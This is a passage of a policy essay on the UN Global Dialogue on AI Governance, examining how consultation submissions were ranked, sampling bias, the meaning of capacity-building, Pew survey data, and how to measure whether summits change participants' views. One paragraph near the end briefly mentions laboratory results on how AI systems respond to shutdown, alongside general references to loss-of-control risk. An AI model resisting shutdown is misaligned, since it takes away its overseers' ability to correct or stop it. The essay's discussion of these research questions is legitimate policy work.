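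The wording of the options favours safety. Someone worried about discrimination could tick human rights, transparency or social implications, while safety was a single theme, broad enough that almost anyone could support it. If 60 out of 100 civil society organisations ticked safety and 55 ticked each of the other three, safety would come first, even though the other three would have 165 ticks between them. Many civil society organisations also count mass surveillance as a safety issue, so a tick for safety does not mean that they share the UK's concern with misuse and loss of control.

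The UN's announcement, carried in full by EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, doesn't give figures for any group or explain how officials classified the respondents. Readers can't tell whether governments preferred capacity-building by two submissions or by fifty. The announcement also names one "area of consensus", that the process should continue beyond July, and cites more than 500 submissions in support, about a third of the total. The other respondents may have agreed without mentioning it, but readers can't infer that from their silence.

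The respondents also chose whether to reply. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Such a response is welcome after the narrow guest lists of earlier summits, but it makes comparisons between groups harder to interpret. If most of the companies that replied were from Europe and most of the governments from Africa, for instance, a difference between regions would look like a difference between groups. Organisations with policy staff are also more likely to reply than those without, and people who consider the UN a waste of time probably didn't reply. The UN could reduce these problems by publishing the number of submissions for each combination of group and region.

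Governments also differ from one another. The European Union wanted the Dialogue to deal explicitly with child safety, and listed human rights, security and the environment among its other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or at its edge. The count for governments may therefore omit the views of the country with the most authority over frontier developers.

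### Whether capacity-building competes with safety

The difference over capacity-building may be smaller than it looks, because the term has at least two meanings: the capacity to use AI and the capacity to govern it. The United Nations describes this part of the Dialogue mainly in the first sense, as access to AI applications, computing power and skills in developing countries. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) uses the second sense, calling for trained regulators, judges and auditors, and for testing tools that work in local languages. It describes this capacity as the foundation of AI governance, arguing that regulators cannot make a frontier model safe if they cannot evaluate it.

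A government that puts capacity-building first may want exactly what a safety researcher wants if it means the second sense, but their aims can conflict in the first sense, since money for wider access also spreads whatever risks the systems carry. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access is desirable in itself, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads. Groups outside government also support capacity-building. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked the Dialogue to find ways to finance it (GSA, 2026), and the United States Council for International Business included it among four aims (USCIB, 2026).

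The Dialogue's outcome was closer to the governments' ranking than to the other groups'. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs observed emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The first two include capacity. Safety, which most other groups had ranked first, is not a separate area, and loss of control does not appear. The co-chairs may have found less agreement on safety, but a reader could not tell from their list what most of the groups had asked for.

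Even a clear ranking of risks can mislead, because two groups with different rankings could support the same programme of work. The World Internet Conference chose its three most pressing risks because they already cause harm, but it matched the response to the type of risk: quick containment for frequent harms, long-term monitoring for gradual ones such as effects on employment, and safeguards before release where the damage might be irreversible. Loss of control gets the strictest precautions even though it is outside the top three.

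### What surveys add

A survey with a proper sample avoids some of the problems of an open consultation. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to about 5,400 adults and 1,000 AI experts in the United States in 2024, and published the results in April 2025. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences.

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. But 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions, one of the harms dropped from the 2026 edition of the safety report.

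Pew also found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People with similar training thus disagreed about how much to trust companies, and more evidence about what models can do might not close that gap.

The Pew survey covers only one country, has no separate results for civil society organisations or government officials, and is old by the standards of the field. Its experts include many people who don't work on frontier models. It is still better evidence of how far apart these groups are than the UN's ranking is, because Pew chose whom to ask.

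More recent comparisons of texts reach similar conclusions. Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) compared four recent open letters on AI governance and found that their concerns converged but their approaches diverged. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reported that governments and companies had reached no consensus on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

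### Whether the summits caused the agreement

Where the groups agree, the summits may not be the reason, because some of the agreement predates them. In May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Bengio, Yi Zeng and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

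More capable models could also explain the growing concern about autonomous systems. The models of 2023 could do little on their own. By July 2026, the UN panel was citing a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Anyone who followed the news could have become more concerned without reading the summit declarations.

Incidents probably changed minds too. The Hindustan Times reported in *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly went offline in June 2026 after a US government directive over cybersecurity. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, told the newspaper that company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had recently asked governments to help set guardrails. An event like this reaches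 ministers, executives and campaigners at the same time, even if they have never met.

Domestic politics explains some of the disagreement better than any argument about evidence. The United States endorsed warnings about frontier AI in 2023 and dismissed "speculative risks" in 2026, although models had become more capable in the meantime. The government had changed, and the new one took a different view of the burdens regulation would impose.

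The case for the summits is strongest where someone can trace a path from a summit to later work. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which nobody else was about to produce. Yi Zeng chaired a roundtable there, sat on the advisory panel for the interim report (Bengio, 2024), and then co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment. That assessment's recommendations now include setting thresholds in advance, as companies promised to do in Seoul, and the UN panel noted that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed their own thresholds. Terms and ideas could have passed from one group to another this way. But Anthropic had a policy with thresholds before Bletchley, and Yi Zeng might have written about loss of control without the summits.

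The summits deserve much of the credit for some shared documents and vocabulary, but there is much less evidence that they changed what anybody believed.

### What a survey of participants would have to measure

A host could find out more by questioning participants before and after a summit. Asking whether they found it useful would not be enough, since most guests are polite. The survey would need to cover each kind of agreement:

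- **Terms:** participants sort ten short cases into categories, and researchers count how often the groups match.
- **Evidence:** participants mark specific findings as established, disputed or unknown, and estimate the probability of a few defined events.
- **Priorities:** participants divide 100 points, or an imaginary budget, between risks, so that giving more to one means giving less to another.
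- **Knowledge of the others:** participants predict how each of the other groups will answer.

The last measure matters because a good discussion may not change people's priorities but may still teach a company executive what worries a trade unionist. People would then guess each other's views more accurately, even if they still disagreed.

The researchers would also need a comparison group of similar people who did not attend, ideally chosen by lottery from a reserve list. Suppose that company participants give loss of control 30 points before a summit and 26 after it, while civil society participants give it 10 before and 16 after. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 10. If the gap in the comparison group shrank from 20 to 13 over the same period, perhaps because of an alarming news story, the summit accounts for only about 3 points of the 10-point reduction.

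The last round of questions should come six months or a year later, once the goodwill from the summit has worn off. With only 20 civil society participants, as at Bletchley, one person's answer changes the group's result by five percentage points, so researchers might have to combine results from several summits. Few ministers would fill in a questionnaire, but their officials might if the answers were anonymous. If the groups' views did converge, someone would still have to check whether the shared view was correct.

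### Whether a record of disagreement is worth more

Someone could object that all three tests reward agreement, which may be the wrong aim. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the UN Dialogue, told the opening session that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". The UK government praised the 2024 interim report for highlighting areas of uncertainty, consensus and dissent. Bengio thinks that setting out scientists' disagreements should encourage research that might settle them.

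There is a good case for recording a dispute where agreed wording would only cover it up. Diplomats can nearly always find a sentence that everyone will sign, such as that AI should benefit humanity, but nobody learns anything from it. If they recorded that some governments doubt that laboratory results on how AI systems respond to shutdown apply to real use, researchers would know what to test next. A useful record would name the groups on each side, the evidence each relies on and the results that would change their minds.

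The argument has limits. A list of disagreements gives a government that wants to do nothing an excuse to wait, and a few dissenters can make a question look more open than it is. Agreed wording, even when vague, also gives campaigners something to quote when a government ignores it. Aneja and Gupta therefore want the Dialogue to separate issues that need more discussion from harms that researchers and affected communities have already documented, and to use the documented harms to set expectations for companies and governments. For example, the UN panel reports that AI-generated child sexual abuse material now circulates more often online. Governments don't need more talks to establish that this is happening, though they may disagree about what developers should have to do about it.
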